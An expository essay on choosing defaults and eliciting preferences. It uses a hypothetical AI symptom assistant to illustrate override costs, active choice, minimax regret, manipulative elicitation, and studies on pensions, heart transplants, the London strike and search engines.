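Under active choice there is no default, so every user gets their favourite option but has to make the effort of choosing it. If that effort counts as a loss of 3 points, the same as overriding a default, the average loss in the example is 3, which is worse than under any of the three defaults. The same holds for any informed users who weigh the effort correctly, because active choice gives each of them the largest loss they could have under a default. If choosing and overriding take equal effort, active choice can do better only if people sometimes keep a default when overriding it would be worth the effort.

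Gabriel Carroll and colleagues were the first to work out when that happens, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). In their model, people are present-biased, meaning they give immediate effort too much weight compared with later benefits. Whether active choice beats a default depends on how strong this bias is. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's formula has a similar implication. If the weight on everyone who stays with the default is negative, the best arrangement is one in which nobody stays with it. The answer also depends on how much users' preferences vary. If all users had the same favourite, the designer could make it the default and nobody would need to choose, however biased they were.

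A designer can get the same effect with a penalty default, one so bad that practically everyone overrides it. Goldin and Reck imagine a law that taxes the whole estate of anyone who dies without a will. The danger is that some people would still not write one. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov similarly objected that taxing people who keep a default can cause large losses if some of them stay passive no matter what.

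Bernheim and Mueller Gastell consider a milder version, in which workers who keep the default pay a fee and the employer returns the money to all workers as an equal bonus. The best fee is (1 − β)γ, the part of the override cost that bias adds. With γ = 3 and β = 1/4, the fee is 2.25. Overriding then costs a worker only 0.75 more than staying, so a worker who counts a quarter of the regret will override when the regret exceeds 3, which is when overriding is worthwhile. Minimising overrides is then the right rule again. The fee corrects for the bias exactly only if everyone has the same override cost and bias. Workers who haven't decided what they want might also change their contribution slightly, without much thought, to avoid the fee.

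### When nobody knows what overriding costs

These results require the designer to know how much of people's reluctance to override reflects a real cost. Goldin and Reck argue that the designer usually can't know this. We can infer the apparent cost from people's behaviour, as the amount that would explain why they don't override more often, but part of it may be a mistake. Goldin and Reck call the real share π.

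If people stay because of the paperwork, π is 1. If they have an irrational attachment to the status quo, or never thought about the matter, π is 0. If they overestimate the paperwork, π is between 0 and 1. With present bias, π equals β. For example, a worker with a real cost of 3 and a β of 1/4 behaves as though overriding costs 12, so π is 1/4. The sign change at β = 1/3 therefore means that, for a continuous setting, if less than a third of the apparent cost is real, people who stay are worse off on average than if they had overridden.

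In the example, suppose users act as though overriding loses them 3 points. Then 30% override the default if it is A, and 50% if it is B or C. Changing π changes the average loss but not these percentages.

| Average loss if this share of the apparent cost is real | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| B: plain-language answer | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 2.40 |
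| C: full explanation | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Active choice | 0 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Active choice is best if less than about 13% of the apparent cost is real, C is best between 13% and a third, and A is best above that. C does well in the middle range because group 1 loses little by overriding it, and group 3, which doesn't override, loses less under C than under A. Above 60%, active choice is the worst of the four. Goldin and Reck prove more generally that active choice is the best policy if π is low enough and the worst if it is high enough, except in special cases such as everyone having the same favourite.

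They estimated the dividing line for one American employer's pension plan at 8% of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee. If the real cost was below that, the firm should have made everyone choose; if it was above, the firm should have minimised overrides by setting the default at the rate that earned the full matching payment. The apparent cost was therefore around $2,000, far more than an hour or two of form-filling could explain. The threshold is well below a third, plausibly because many employees wanted exactly the matching rate and lost nothing by keeping it.

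Goldin and Reck conclude that active choice may well have been better for this firm, whereas Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov had recommended minimising overrides. A real cost of $160 seems high for someone who already knows how much to save and low for someone who would need to hire an adviser. The case for active choice is also weaker if employees save too little even when they choose for themselves, and Goldin and Reck's results then favour a fairly high default.

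Goldin and Reck cite two studies, mainly of health insurance, in which the estimated cost of switching fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once researchers allowed for inattention. That helps explain why people don't switch, but a designer still has to decide whether paying attention is a burden that people reasonably avoid, and more data may not settle that.

### Doubt as a disagreement

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggest using social choice methods when a designer is unsure whether override costs are real. The designer then has two views of the same person's welfare and can treat them like the views of two people who disagree. If the designer can give each view a probability, the probabilities serve as weights in place of group sizes, and the designer can choose the default with the best average. With even odds,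 the example gives the figures in the 50% column, and A is the best default.

Averaging the views ranks two defaults equally if their means are equal, even when the views differ widely on one and nearly agree on the other. A cautious designer might prefer the one with closer agreement. The gap between the views is the apparent burden of overriding multiplied by the share of users who override. This is 0.9 points for A, 1.5 for B and C, and 3 for active choice. Such a designer would therefore favour defaults that few people override.

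If the designer can't settle on probabilities, Naik and Reck judge each policy by the least favourable of the plausible ones. A real cost can only make a user worse off than an imaginary one, so this always means using the highest plausible probability that the cost is real. If every probability is plausible, the designer compares the figures in the 100% column and picks A. In their illustrative model, users' ideals have a bell-shaped spread, and the best default for any given probability is either the average ideal or the most extreme setting available, which makes most people override. Under the cautious rule, the designer chooses the extreme setting only if no plausible probability favours the average ideal. Otherwise the designer chooses the average ideal, apart from ties at the boundary.

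Conflicting views about a given user's override cost are only partly like disagreement between people, because at most one of the views is correct. They are more like the states in Savage's table, and we can calculate the designer's regret for each. If the cost is real, A is the best policy and C falls short of it by 0.4 points. If the cost is imaginary, active choice is best, and A falls short by 0.4 points and C by 0.2. The largest shortfall is therefore 0.4 points for both A and C, and 1.7 for active choice. So the argument against forcing a choice holds whichever cautious rule we use, but the argument for A over C depends on the rule.

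### Users who don't know what they want

In *Rethinking Nudge* (2020), the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar think economists have focused too much on the effort of overriding a default, which may be a single click, and should focus instead on the effort of finding out whether to override it. To make an informed choice of pension contribution, someone has to project their lifetime income and future needs. Many people won't do that, but they may still override the default on a hunch.

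In their example, a default can give people high or low protection, such as a longer or shorter warranty. Low protection is worth 0 to everyone. High protection is worth −10 to 60% of people, because it raises the price, and 20 to the other 40%. Overriding the default subtracts 1. If people know which type they are, the low default gives an average value of 0.4 × (20 − 1) = 7.6 and the high default gives 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 1 = 7.4, so the low default, which suits the majority, is slightly better.

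Now suppose people don't know their type, only that high protection is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2 on average. Under the low default, everyone who stays uninformed pays 1 to switch and expects to gain 1 overall. Under the high default, they keep high protection and expect to gain 2. The value of finding out their type is 7.6 − 1 = 6.6 under the low default and 7.4 − 2 = 5.4 under the high one. People will find out only if it costs less than the value under their default.

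| Cost of finding out | Average value, low default | Average value, high default | Override low | Override high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 60% |
| 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 40% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 100% | 0% |

Counting overrides gives the right answer in three of the four rows. It fails when finding out costs 5.5, because the count leaves out the value of the information that the low default encourages people to get. When finding out costs 6, the low default encourages people to learn just as much, but the information is no longer worth that cost compared with giving everyone high protection.

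The count is less reliable as evidence of what suits people. In the last row, everyone overrides the low default, including the 60% who were better off with it. They had no regret under the default but lose 11 points by leaving it, 1 for the override and 10 because the alternative is worth −10 to them. The override cost therefore no longer caps their loss. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that neither Thaler and Sunstein's rule nor the 2015 pension simulations separate informed overrides from uninformed ones. They would choose the default that most people would want given what they know, even if they know little. Where people are wrong about the average value too, that default saves them the cost of an override they would have made anyway but doesn't correct their mistake.

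Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's evidence that uninformed overriding is common is mixed. In one set of American pension plans where the default was no contribution, about 60% of employees started contributing within three years. In plans with automatic enrolment, 57% of employees were contributing more than the default, typically about 3%, after 30 months. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar consider much of this overriding uninformed because few employees had done the calculations. But an employee can be right that 3% is too low without knowing the ideal rate.

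Overdrafts are a more worrying case. In 2010 the Federal Reserve barred banks from charging fees for debit card overdrafts unless the customer opted in. The rule was meant to protect frequent overdrafters, but 45% of them opted in. This doesn't prove that they were mistaken, since some may have valued being able to make the payment.

Lack of information can also keep people at the default. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite an experiment in Afghanistan in which employees became much more likely to override their default savings rate after a financial consultation. Whether uninformed people keep a default or leave it depends on how good it looks to them. In the warranty example, ignorance makes everyone leave the low default and keep the high one.

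The symptom assistant shows how the effort of deciding could weaken the rule of minimising overrides. Suppose new users know the average value of each option but not which group they belong to, and overriding again subtracts 3 points. Users who don't work out their own preferences never override, because even moving from B to A would gain them only 2 points on average. Working out their preferences would be worth an average of 0.6 points under A, 1.5 under B and 0.5 under C. If the effort subtracts 1 point, users do this only under B, and half of them then override.

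Under A and C, everyone keeps the default, and the average loss returns to the full 1.9 points of regret for A and 2.2 for C. The designer sees no overrides under either default, so they can't tell from the override count which one is better.

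## Asking a population what it prefers

When override counts don't show which of two defaults is better, the designer can ask users what they want. This is a form of elicitation, which also includes learning people's preferences from their choices. Few people will answer forty questions about a symptom assistant, so the designer must choose which questions to ask and when to stop. Minimax regret can help with both decisions if the designer applies it to their own uncertainty about what users prefer instead of to the users' losses.

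### Regret about what the designer doesn't know

The designer can limit their own regret, measured here in average value, in three steps:

1. Take an option x and a rival y. Of all the possibilities that fit what the designer knows, find the one that favours y most, and work out how far y would beat x.
2. Do this for every rival. The largest result is the maximum regret of x, the most the designer could lose by choosing it.
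3. Choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

In symbols, the first two steps are

advantage of y over x = max over v in V of [s(y, v) − s(x, v)]

maximum regret of x = max over y of (advantage of y over x)

where V is the set of possibilities that fit what the designer knows, and s(x, v) is the average value of option x if possibility v is true.

Suppose the designer of the symptom assistant knows what each option is worth to each group but not how large the groups are. Language settings on users' phones show that group 3 makes up 20% of users. In a survey, 30% of users turn out to belong to group 1 and 20% to group 2, while the other 30% don't reply. Group 2's true share could therefore be anything from 20% to 50%. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.)

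If group 2's share is p, the average value is 8.2 − 8p for A, 3.8 for B and 5.2 + p for C. The table shows how far each option's average could fall below each of the others.

| Default chosen | Shortfall against A | Against B | Against C | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | – | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B: plain-language answer | 2.8 | – | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| C: full explanation | 1.2 | −1.6 | – | 1.2 |

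A negative figure means the rival is worse in every possible case, so B can't be the best. A does worst against C if group 2 has 50% of users, and C does worst against A if group 2 has 20%. C has the smaller maximum regret, so the designer chooses C.

Minimax regret gives the same answer here as assuming that p is 35%, the middle of its range, because there are only two serious candidates and the difference between them changes steadily with p. The choice therefore depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the designer thought that group 2 could be as small as 10%, C might fall short by 2.1 points and the designer would choose A. With minimax regret, the designer doesn't have to guess how likely each share is, but still has to set the limits carefully.

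### Asking about the leader and its rival

*Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses minimax regret to choose products and decide what to ask next when users' preferences are only partly known. A designer using this method finds the option with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by the most, then asks the question whose answer could most reduce that rival's advantage.

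In the example, the leading option is C and its rival is A. They are equally good when group 2 makes up a third of users, so the designer should ask whether its share is above a third. If it is, C is the best default, and if it isn't, A is at least as good as C. Either way, the maximum regret falls to zero after one question. Asking whether the share is above 40% would be less useful. A yes would show that C is best, but a no would leave a range from 20% to 40%, in which either option could still be better. Asking how much group 1 dislikes B would not help the designer choose between A and C.

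The designer can also stop before the maximum regret reaches zero. If finding out more would leave users worse off by more than 1.2 points on average, it makes sense to choose C straight away.

### Voting with partial rankings

In 2011, Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, extended the method to elections in which voters have revealed only part of their rankings. They concentrated on the Borda count (one point for each option beaten). To find the largest possible advantage of y over x, they take each voter separately and fill in the unknown parts of the ranking in the way that suits y best:

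- If the voter is known to prefer x, they put as few options as possible between x and y.
- If the voter is known to prefer y, they put as many options as possible between y and x.
- If nobody knows which the voter prefers, they put y above x, with as many options as possible in between.

The advantage is the sum of the gaps. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of voters, so the method is practical for large populations if the menu is fairly short.

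Suppose the assistant has ten users, five in group 1, three in group 2 and two in group 3, and the designer knows only each user's favourite. The five users in group 1 put A first, so A leads C by at least 5 points in that group. But the three users in group 2 could each rank A last, 2 points behind C, and the two in group 3 could each rank A 1 point behind C. C would then lead A by 8 points across those two groups and by 3 points overall. A's maximum regret is therefore 3, compared with 9 for C and 11 for B, so A is the provisional choice.

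The designer next asks the two users in group 3 whether they prefer A or C, because they are the only ones who haven't revealed this. Both prefer C. Once any five of the other eight users have ranked their two remaining options, the designer knows that no option can beat C. This takes seven questions instead of the ten needed for complete rankings.

As before, the Borda count picks C although A has the higher average value, and better questions about rankings can't change that.

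*Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) reports tests on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 ballots from the Dublin North constituency in the 2002 Irish election, each ranking all 12 candidates. The simulated voters answered either by comparing two options or by naming their next favourite. The table compares the approach with asking questions at random and with asking whatever would reveal most about a voter's ranking, whether or not the answer affected the result.

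| Questions per voter until the winner is certain | Leader and rival | Most revealing | Random | Full ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi, comparing two options | 11.8 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 25 |
| Sushi, naming the next favourite | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Dublin, comparing two options | 18.6 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 33 |
| Dublin, naming the next favourite | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 11 |

Voters had to answer roughly half as many comparisons as a full ranking takes. When voters compared two options at a time, asking the most revealing questions worked no better than asking random ones, because much of what the designer learned didn't affect who won. A designer who accepts some risk of error needs even fewer comparisons. In the Dublin data, about six comparisons per voter cut the maximum regret to 18% of its starting value, while the other two methods needed 24 to 26.

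Lu and Boutilier also simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 options using a Mallows model, in which each voter's ranking is a random variation on a common one. The designer had to ask more questions as the rankings varied more, and needed nearly complete rankings when they had almost nothing in common. The method saves the most effort when users largely agree, which is also when the choice of default is least contentious.

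Minimax regret sometimes picks an option that could not win however the voters' incomplete rankings were filled in. Suppose there are five voters. The first approves of P and Q, and the second of Q and R. Each of the others approves of P, R or both, but not Q, and we don't know which. Q has exactly 2 votes, so it must lose, because either P or R has at least 3. No option can get more than 4, so Q can trail the winner by at most 2 votes, while P or R could trail by 3. Minimax regret therefore picks Q. Lu and Boutilier see nothing wrong with this, since the designer is limiting a possible loss. But a designer might find it hard to defend a default that is certain not to be the best.

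### Steering the result through the questions

Whoever decides which questions to ask can influence which option wins. Dey (2018), in *Manipulative Elicitation*, gives an example with an election in which the option with the most first places wins. Suppose 99 of 100 voters put X first and one puts W first. The organiser collects only statements of the form "I prefer W to this option", and leaves out every comparison that W loses. W is then sure of one vote and could trail the winner by at most 98. Every other option could trail by 100, because for all the organiser officially knows, W is everyone's favourite. Minimax regret therefore picks W. (Dey gives W's figure as 99, which seems to overlook its one certain vote.)

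Dey proves that this attack works for any option under most common scoring rules, unless the option has the lowest possible score, as it would under the Borda count if every voter ranked it last. The attack depends on which preferences the organiser collects, not on the order of the questions, but order matters in practice because a designer who stops early has only the answers to the first questions.

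The symptom assistant is open to a milder version that uses only honest answers. Suppose group 2's true share is 40%, so C is better than A by 0.6 points, and the designer has correctly chosen C using the range from 20% to 50%. A colleague who favours A and has a good idea of the true share proposes checking whether it is below 45%. The check confirms that it is, which narrows the range to between 20% and 45%. A could now fall short by at most 1.05 points and C by 1.2, so the designer switches to A. The switch lowers the maximum regret but raises the actual loss from 0 to 0.6.

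Dey's election requires the organiser to know the answers beforehand or to discard some of them. An organiser who asked people whether they preferred W or X, and recorded both kinds of answer, would soon learn how popular X was. Dey's remedy is to require a minimum number of voters to compare each pair of options. Working out how to manipulate the election then becomes NP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. But that result concerns elections with a growing number of options, and probably gives little protection when there are only three or four.

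A simpler safeguard is to publish the remaining maximum regret along with the choice. If it is zero, the chosen option has the best score whatever the missing answers are, so selective questioning can't have produced a false winner. If it is 98 votes out of 100, the organiser still knows almost nothing about which option would score best.

### Two objections from heart transplants

A designer who wants to reuse what they learn about people's preferences may need to know more than which option won one contest. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what they want from the American system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared the results of two whole policies on six measures, such as years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate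 for disadvantaged patients, rather than choosing which of two patients should get a heart. They could also answer that a pair was too close to call.

The researchers assumed that each person gives every measure a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the first phase, the person answers up to 30 questions, and each answer rules out some combinations of weights. If the answers don't determine the weights, a second phase starts with a long list of candidate weights. The person ranks a sample of outcomes, and the ranking eliminates the candidates that are inconsistent with it.

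The 26 participants who finished answered 40 questions on average. The fitted weights then predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding pairs they called too close. On average, participants gave the most weight to years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28). The researchers used the average weights to design a new policy. In simulations based on 2019 data, it achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Giving each heart to the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92%, so most of the improvement didn't require detailed knowledge of people's preferences.

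Zilberstein and colleagues object to the usual minimax regret method partly because it doesn't limit the number of questions in advance. The designer can calculate the maximum regret at any stage but can't guarantee when it will be small enough. Their own method has a proven limit on the expected number of questions.

This objection applies to the popular shortcuts more than to minimax regret itself. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues report in *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation* that one of their methods provably reduces regret quickly, but that other strategies without this guarantee found good options with far fewer questions in practice. Even with a guarantee, the length of the transplant survey was unpredictable for the people taking it, who needed anywhere from 17 to 74 questions. A short menu limits the number of questions anyway, because a user with three options can make only three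 comparisons.

The other objection is that a small regret on one menu may not carry over to another. Suppose the designer of the symptom assistant has learned only that group 2 has more than a third of users, which is enough to choose C from the original menu. The designer later adds an option G, worth 9 to group 1 and 3 to each of the other groups. G is better than C whenever group 2's share is below about 37%, so knowing that the share is above a third is no longer enough to choose between them. A designer who had measured the actual share could have reused that measurement.

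Zilberstein and colleagues show how to adapt minimax regret to this purpose. They treat every possible set of weights as an option on the menu, with each set scaled to have length 1. The regret of an estimate û when the truth is u is then

1 − û · u = ½ ‖û − u‖²

so a small maximum regret guarantees that the estimated weights are close to the true ones. In simulations, their own method reached a given accuracy with fewer questions than this version of minimax regret. But it was a contest to learn everything about a person's weights, which the original method avoids on purpose. Learning everything is worth the extra questions if the menu changes often, as it may for an assistant whose developer keeps producing new kinds of answer.

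### Whom to ask

Some developers of AI assistants now use another AI model to predict people's preferences and save human answers for the cases that need them. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so the developers have to decide whose answers to pay for. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) turn this into a choice between social objectives. They give each person an accuracy score, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the data about that person's preferences. A human answer removes the error for that comparison. The benefit of asking person i about comparison j is roughly

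(e_ij / M) × w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where e_ij is the estimated error of the AI's prediction, M is the number of comparisons per person, w_i is the person's weight and U_i is their current accuracy score. At ρ = 1, the last factor disappears and the designer maximises average accuracy. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the data represents badly. At ρ = −5, a person with a score of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as one with 0.87, and at very low values the designer is applying maximin to accuracy.

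Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of invented people with computer-generated preferences, collecting 20% of the answers. The table shows the accuracy scores, as percentages, for their African collection. The priority group is a random 10% of people. In the last row, its members have double weight and ρ is −5.

| How the designer spends the budget | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
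| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No human answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| To raise the average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| With both priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Finding the comparisons that the AI gets wrong helped everyone, including the worst-represented people. Giving those people extra weight, without a priority group, raised their score by at most another 0.3 points in the four main collections. Doubling the priority group's weight without lowering ρ raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the budget on a tenth of the people and made everyone else's data worse.

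These differences shrank once the researchers trained an assistant on the data. In the two collections where they compared four settings of the priorities, the assistant's scores for predicting preferences differed by at most 0.13 points. The method as a whole, however, achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of human answers would have brought, using a fifth of them.

Ding and colleagues estimate the AI's errors by comparing its predictions with those of three other models. If all four confidently make the same mistake about a group, the estimated error is small and the designer won't ask that group anything. This could well happen with group 3, whose preferences may be rare in the text that such models learn from. Setting aside part of the budget to ask people chosen at random would give the designer a chance to detect the mistake.

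Questions designed to decide between A and C could miss group 3 for a different reason. Mistaking a group 2 member for a group 1 member changes C's apparent advantage by 9 points, while mistaking a group 3 member for a group 2 member changes it by only 4. A designer with a small budget would therefore concentrate on telling groups 1 and 2 apart, and might never learn that group 3 needs an option that isn't offered.

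### People who don't answer

Every method so far assumes that people will answer the designer's questions. The Dublin test used only the 8% of 43,942 ballots that ranked all 12 candidates. The other voters may have had no opinion about the remaining candidates, or may not have thought ranking them worth the trouble. If a designer asked these voters for more comparisons, some would probably give blank or careless answers, so the question counts in the table are likely to be too low.

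The heart-transplant study recruited participants from academic communities and excluded those who quit before the end, which they did after about eight questions. Those who remained were unusually patient and perhaps unusually comfortable with tables of percentages. Participants disagreed considerably, so who takes part could affect the result. The average weight on transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A panel of patients on the waiting list might have produced quite different weights.

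In the symptom assistant's survey, 30% of users didn't reply. If the designer assumes that they resemble those who did, group 2 has 32% of users and A is better by 0.12 points. If the designer assumes nothing about them, group 2's share could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and minimax regret selects C. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow that range. The designer has to reach some of the nonrespondents, but not all. C is certain to be better once 45% of nonrespondents are known to be in group 2, and A is once 56% are known to be in group 1.

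The designer in this example was lucky to know group 3's share from its phone settings. An English-language survey would have missed most of the group, and the replies would not have shown that anyone was missing.

### What comparisons can't express

Even a user who answers every question may have views that the questions don't let them express. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who are asked how an automated system should decide particular cases, but who also have priorities for the system as a whole. For example, a person may want an assistant to serve people with little English about as well as it serves everyone else. Comparing two answers about a headache can't capture that wish, because which answer is better depends on what other users get. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected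 from such comparisons, even by a researcher who suspects they exist.

The transplant survey partly avoids this problem, because its participants compared the results of whole policies and could see how each policy treated disadvantaged patients. They could express concern for fairness, but only for the kinds the researchers had listed.

People may also be unable to choose. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where the options don't differ in any important way, from conflict, where there are strong reasons for each option, as in a choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers. People in either state may answer arbitrarily if they are forced to choose. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, forced answers made the results much less accurate by some measures and slightly less by others. Letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed,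 even when one response covered both indifference and conflict. An "I can't decide" button is therefore an easy improvement, although the evidence for how much it helps comes from simulated people.

Flanigan and Si mention a recent proof that asking each person for very few comparisons can't give a designer concerned with inequality the information they need about a population. In the symptom assistant's population, 50% of users prefer A to B, 50% prefer A to C and 80% prefer C to B. A second population would produce the same percentages if 30% ranked the options A, C, B, 20% ranked them A, B, C, and 50% ranked them C, B, A, but B would be nobody's favourite. If each user answers a single comparison, the designer can't tell the two populations apart, however many users reply. Asking each user to compare B with both A and C would reveal the difference, because 20% of users in the first population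 would choose B both times and nobody in the second would.

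## Measuring regret when users do not know the alternatives

Users can answer every question honestly and still mislead the designer if they have never seen the option that would suit them best. Override counts have the same weakness. Suppose that A is the default, overriding it takes effort worth 3 points, and nobody in group 2 has noticed option C. Members of group 2 know only A and B, which they value at 2 and 4. Switching to B would gain them 2 points, which is less than the effort of overriding, so they stay with A. Group 3 stays for the same reason, and nobody overrides A.

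| Default | Users who override | Average loss | Average loss if group 2 knew of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 0% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| C: full explanation | 50% | 1.7 | 1.7 |

C is the better default, even though A looks perfect by the override count. The effort of overriding a default limits a user's loss only if the user knows of a better option.

### What staying with a default can mean

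A user who keeps the default may prefer it, may find overriding too much trouble, or may not know of anything better. If nobody overrides A, all users might belong to group 1 and lose nothing. Or they might know about every option but find overriding as bad as losing 6 points, which makes the average loss 1.9. The average loss is also 1.9 if group 2 has never noticed C. The designer sees the same behaviour in all three cases, but should change nothing in the first, make the settings page easier to use in the second, and show people C in the third.

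Economists call this an identification problem. Manski defines it as a case where even unlimited observations, combined with the researcher's assumptions, don't reveal the quantity of interest. Another million users would not help the designer, because they would also keep A. Manski says the problem arises because nobody can observe the outcome of a policy that wasn't carried out. User regret always depends on such an outcome, because it compares the default with what the user would have got from the best alternative.

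### Asking people whether they would choose again

The simplest approach is to ask people whether they would now choose something else. *The Downside of Defaults* (Brown, Farrell and Weisbenner, 2012) did this with members of the pension system for Illinois state universities. New employees have six months to choose one of three plans. Those who do nothing go into a traditional plan, which pays a pension for life but is less generous to people who leave early. Nobody can change plans afterwards, so a bad default can do lasting damage.

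In August 2012 the pension system emailed 60,625 members who had joined since 1999 to ask which plan they would pick if they could make the original choice again under the same rules. It received 6,065 usable answers. Of those who had defaulted, 28.2% named a different plan, compared with 18.8% of those who had made an active choice. About 32% of defaulters and about 20% of active choosers didn't know. Among defaulters, 16.6% had a strong wish to change, compared with 7.4% of active choosers.

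Brown and colleagues also asked defaulters why they had defaulted. Members could rate several reasons as very important.

| Reason for defaulting | Defaulters who rated it very important | Of these, would choose another plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would have chosen the default anyway | about 40% | 12% |
| Didn't have enough information | over 35% | 39% |
| Too busy, or forgot | about 30% | 43% |
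| Didn't know they could choose | 29% | 34% |
| Needed more time | about 24% | 48% |

These answers partly separate the explanations for staying. Many defaulters wanted the default plan and did nothing to avoid the paperwork, and few of them regretted it. Regret was much more common among people who had run out of time or lacked information.

The survey can't show that the default caused the extra regret. Brown and colleagues point out that defaulters were less satisfied even than people who had actively chosen the same plan, and infer that the cause was defaulting rather than the plan. But people who actively chose the traditional plan did so because it appealed to them, so we would expect them to like it more. Some defaulters might have chosen badly if the system had forced them to choose.

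A bigger problem is that people who know little may report too little regret. Defaulters who could correctly answer two questions about when each plan pays more were 23 percentage points more likely to want a different plan, after adjusting for other differences. Those who had discovered since joining that some of their information was wrong were 18 points more likely to want one, and those who had learned that similar people chose differently were 17% more likely. This suggests that some contented members would be less contented if they knew more. However, unhappy members may have gone looking for information, and hearing about a colleague's choice can make people doubt their own plan even when it suits them.

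People who avoid decisions may also avoid reconsidering them. In Brown, Farrell and Weisbenner (2015), *Decision-Making Approaches and the Propensity to Default*, members who were content to leave decisions to others were less likely to want another plan. In the 2012 analysis, defaulters who had found the choice too complex were 10 percentage points less likely to want another plan, after the researchers adjusted for their other reasons for defaulting. Brown and colleagues speculate that these members didn't want to face the decision again, but have no direct evidence for this.

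In the symptom assistant, a survey of users under default A would find that groups 2 and 3 both prefer B by 2 points. The designer would estimate average regret at 1.0, but the true figure is 1.9 because group 2 doesn't know that C would give it another 3 points. Naming C in the survey might not help much, since people who have never had a full explanation may not know how much they would value one.

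### Commuters who had to try another route

People can learn what an untried option is like by having to use it. In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. A commuter's usual route works much like a default, because they take it when they don't think about which way to go.

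Among these commuters, 6,946 had made the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after services returned to normal, those who had deviated during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be travelling by a different route than those who hadn't. All of them could have gone back to their old route, so those who stayed away presumably preferred the new one.

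The 5.4-point figure may be too high, because people who deviated during the strike may be more willing to change routes anyway. Comparing commuters whose usual station closed with those whose station stayed open gives a difference of 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues think this understates the effect, since a commuter could also lose a connecting station, which the records don't show. The data end a week after the strike, so we can't tell how many people changed routes permanently.

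People had plausibly missed the better routes because they lacked information. The Underground map distorts distances, and commuters in areas with more distortion were generally more likely to switch routes after the strike. Those on slower lines also tended to switch more often.

On average, the commuters who had deviated cut their journey by about 20 seconds more than the others, from a typical journey of 32 minutes. This average includes the large majority who kept their old route. If the whole saving went to the 5% or so who changed, each of them saved six or seven minutes. The group's average regret was therefore small, although a few people in it had been losing a lot of time every day.

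Perhaps these commuters had sensibly decided that looking for a better route wasn't worth the trouble. Larcom and colleagues calculate that trying the best untested route for a day was worth about £380, assuming any time saved would last four years. They find it implausible that one day's experiment could cost a commuter that much. But the saving is less than 12 hours, so the calculation values an hour at about £33. At the average take-home pay of a full-time Londoner, roughly £13 an hour on the paper's income figures, the experiment would be worth about £150. That is still a lot for one morning's inconvenience. The abstract of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version says, slightly more cautiously, that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

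Larcom and colleagues estimate that commuters as a group eventually saved more time than they lost because of the strike. But about 95% of the affected commuters found nothing better, and on strike days their journeys took an average of 4.5 minutes longer each way. A designer who makes people try new options may likewise inconvenience most users to benefit a few. The commuters who went back to their old routes may have had regret too, since they had tried only one or two of the alternatives, on crowded trains.

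### Paying people to try another search engine

Experimenters can separate the reasons people stay with a default more directly by removing them one at a time. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues did this with the default search engine on people's computers in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They recruited paid survey-takers in the United States, recorded their searches through a browser extension, and randomly assigned most of the Google users to one of four groups. The final sample of 1,461 people included a few Bing users.

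| What happened to the Google users | Barriers removed | Share of searches on Bing at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | None | about 1% |
| Chose a default, with help changing it | Effort and inattention | 2.5% |
| Received an offer of payment to use Bing for two weeks, then chose a default | Effort, inattention and unfamiliarity | 22% |
| Received $10 if they changed their default to Bing for two days, with no reminder to change back | Unfamiliarity | about 40% |

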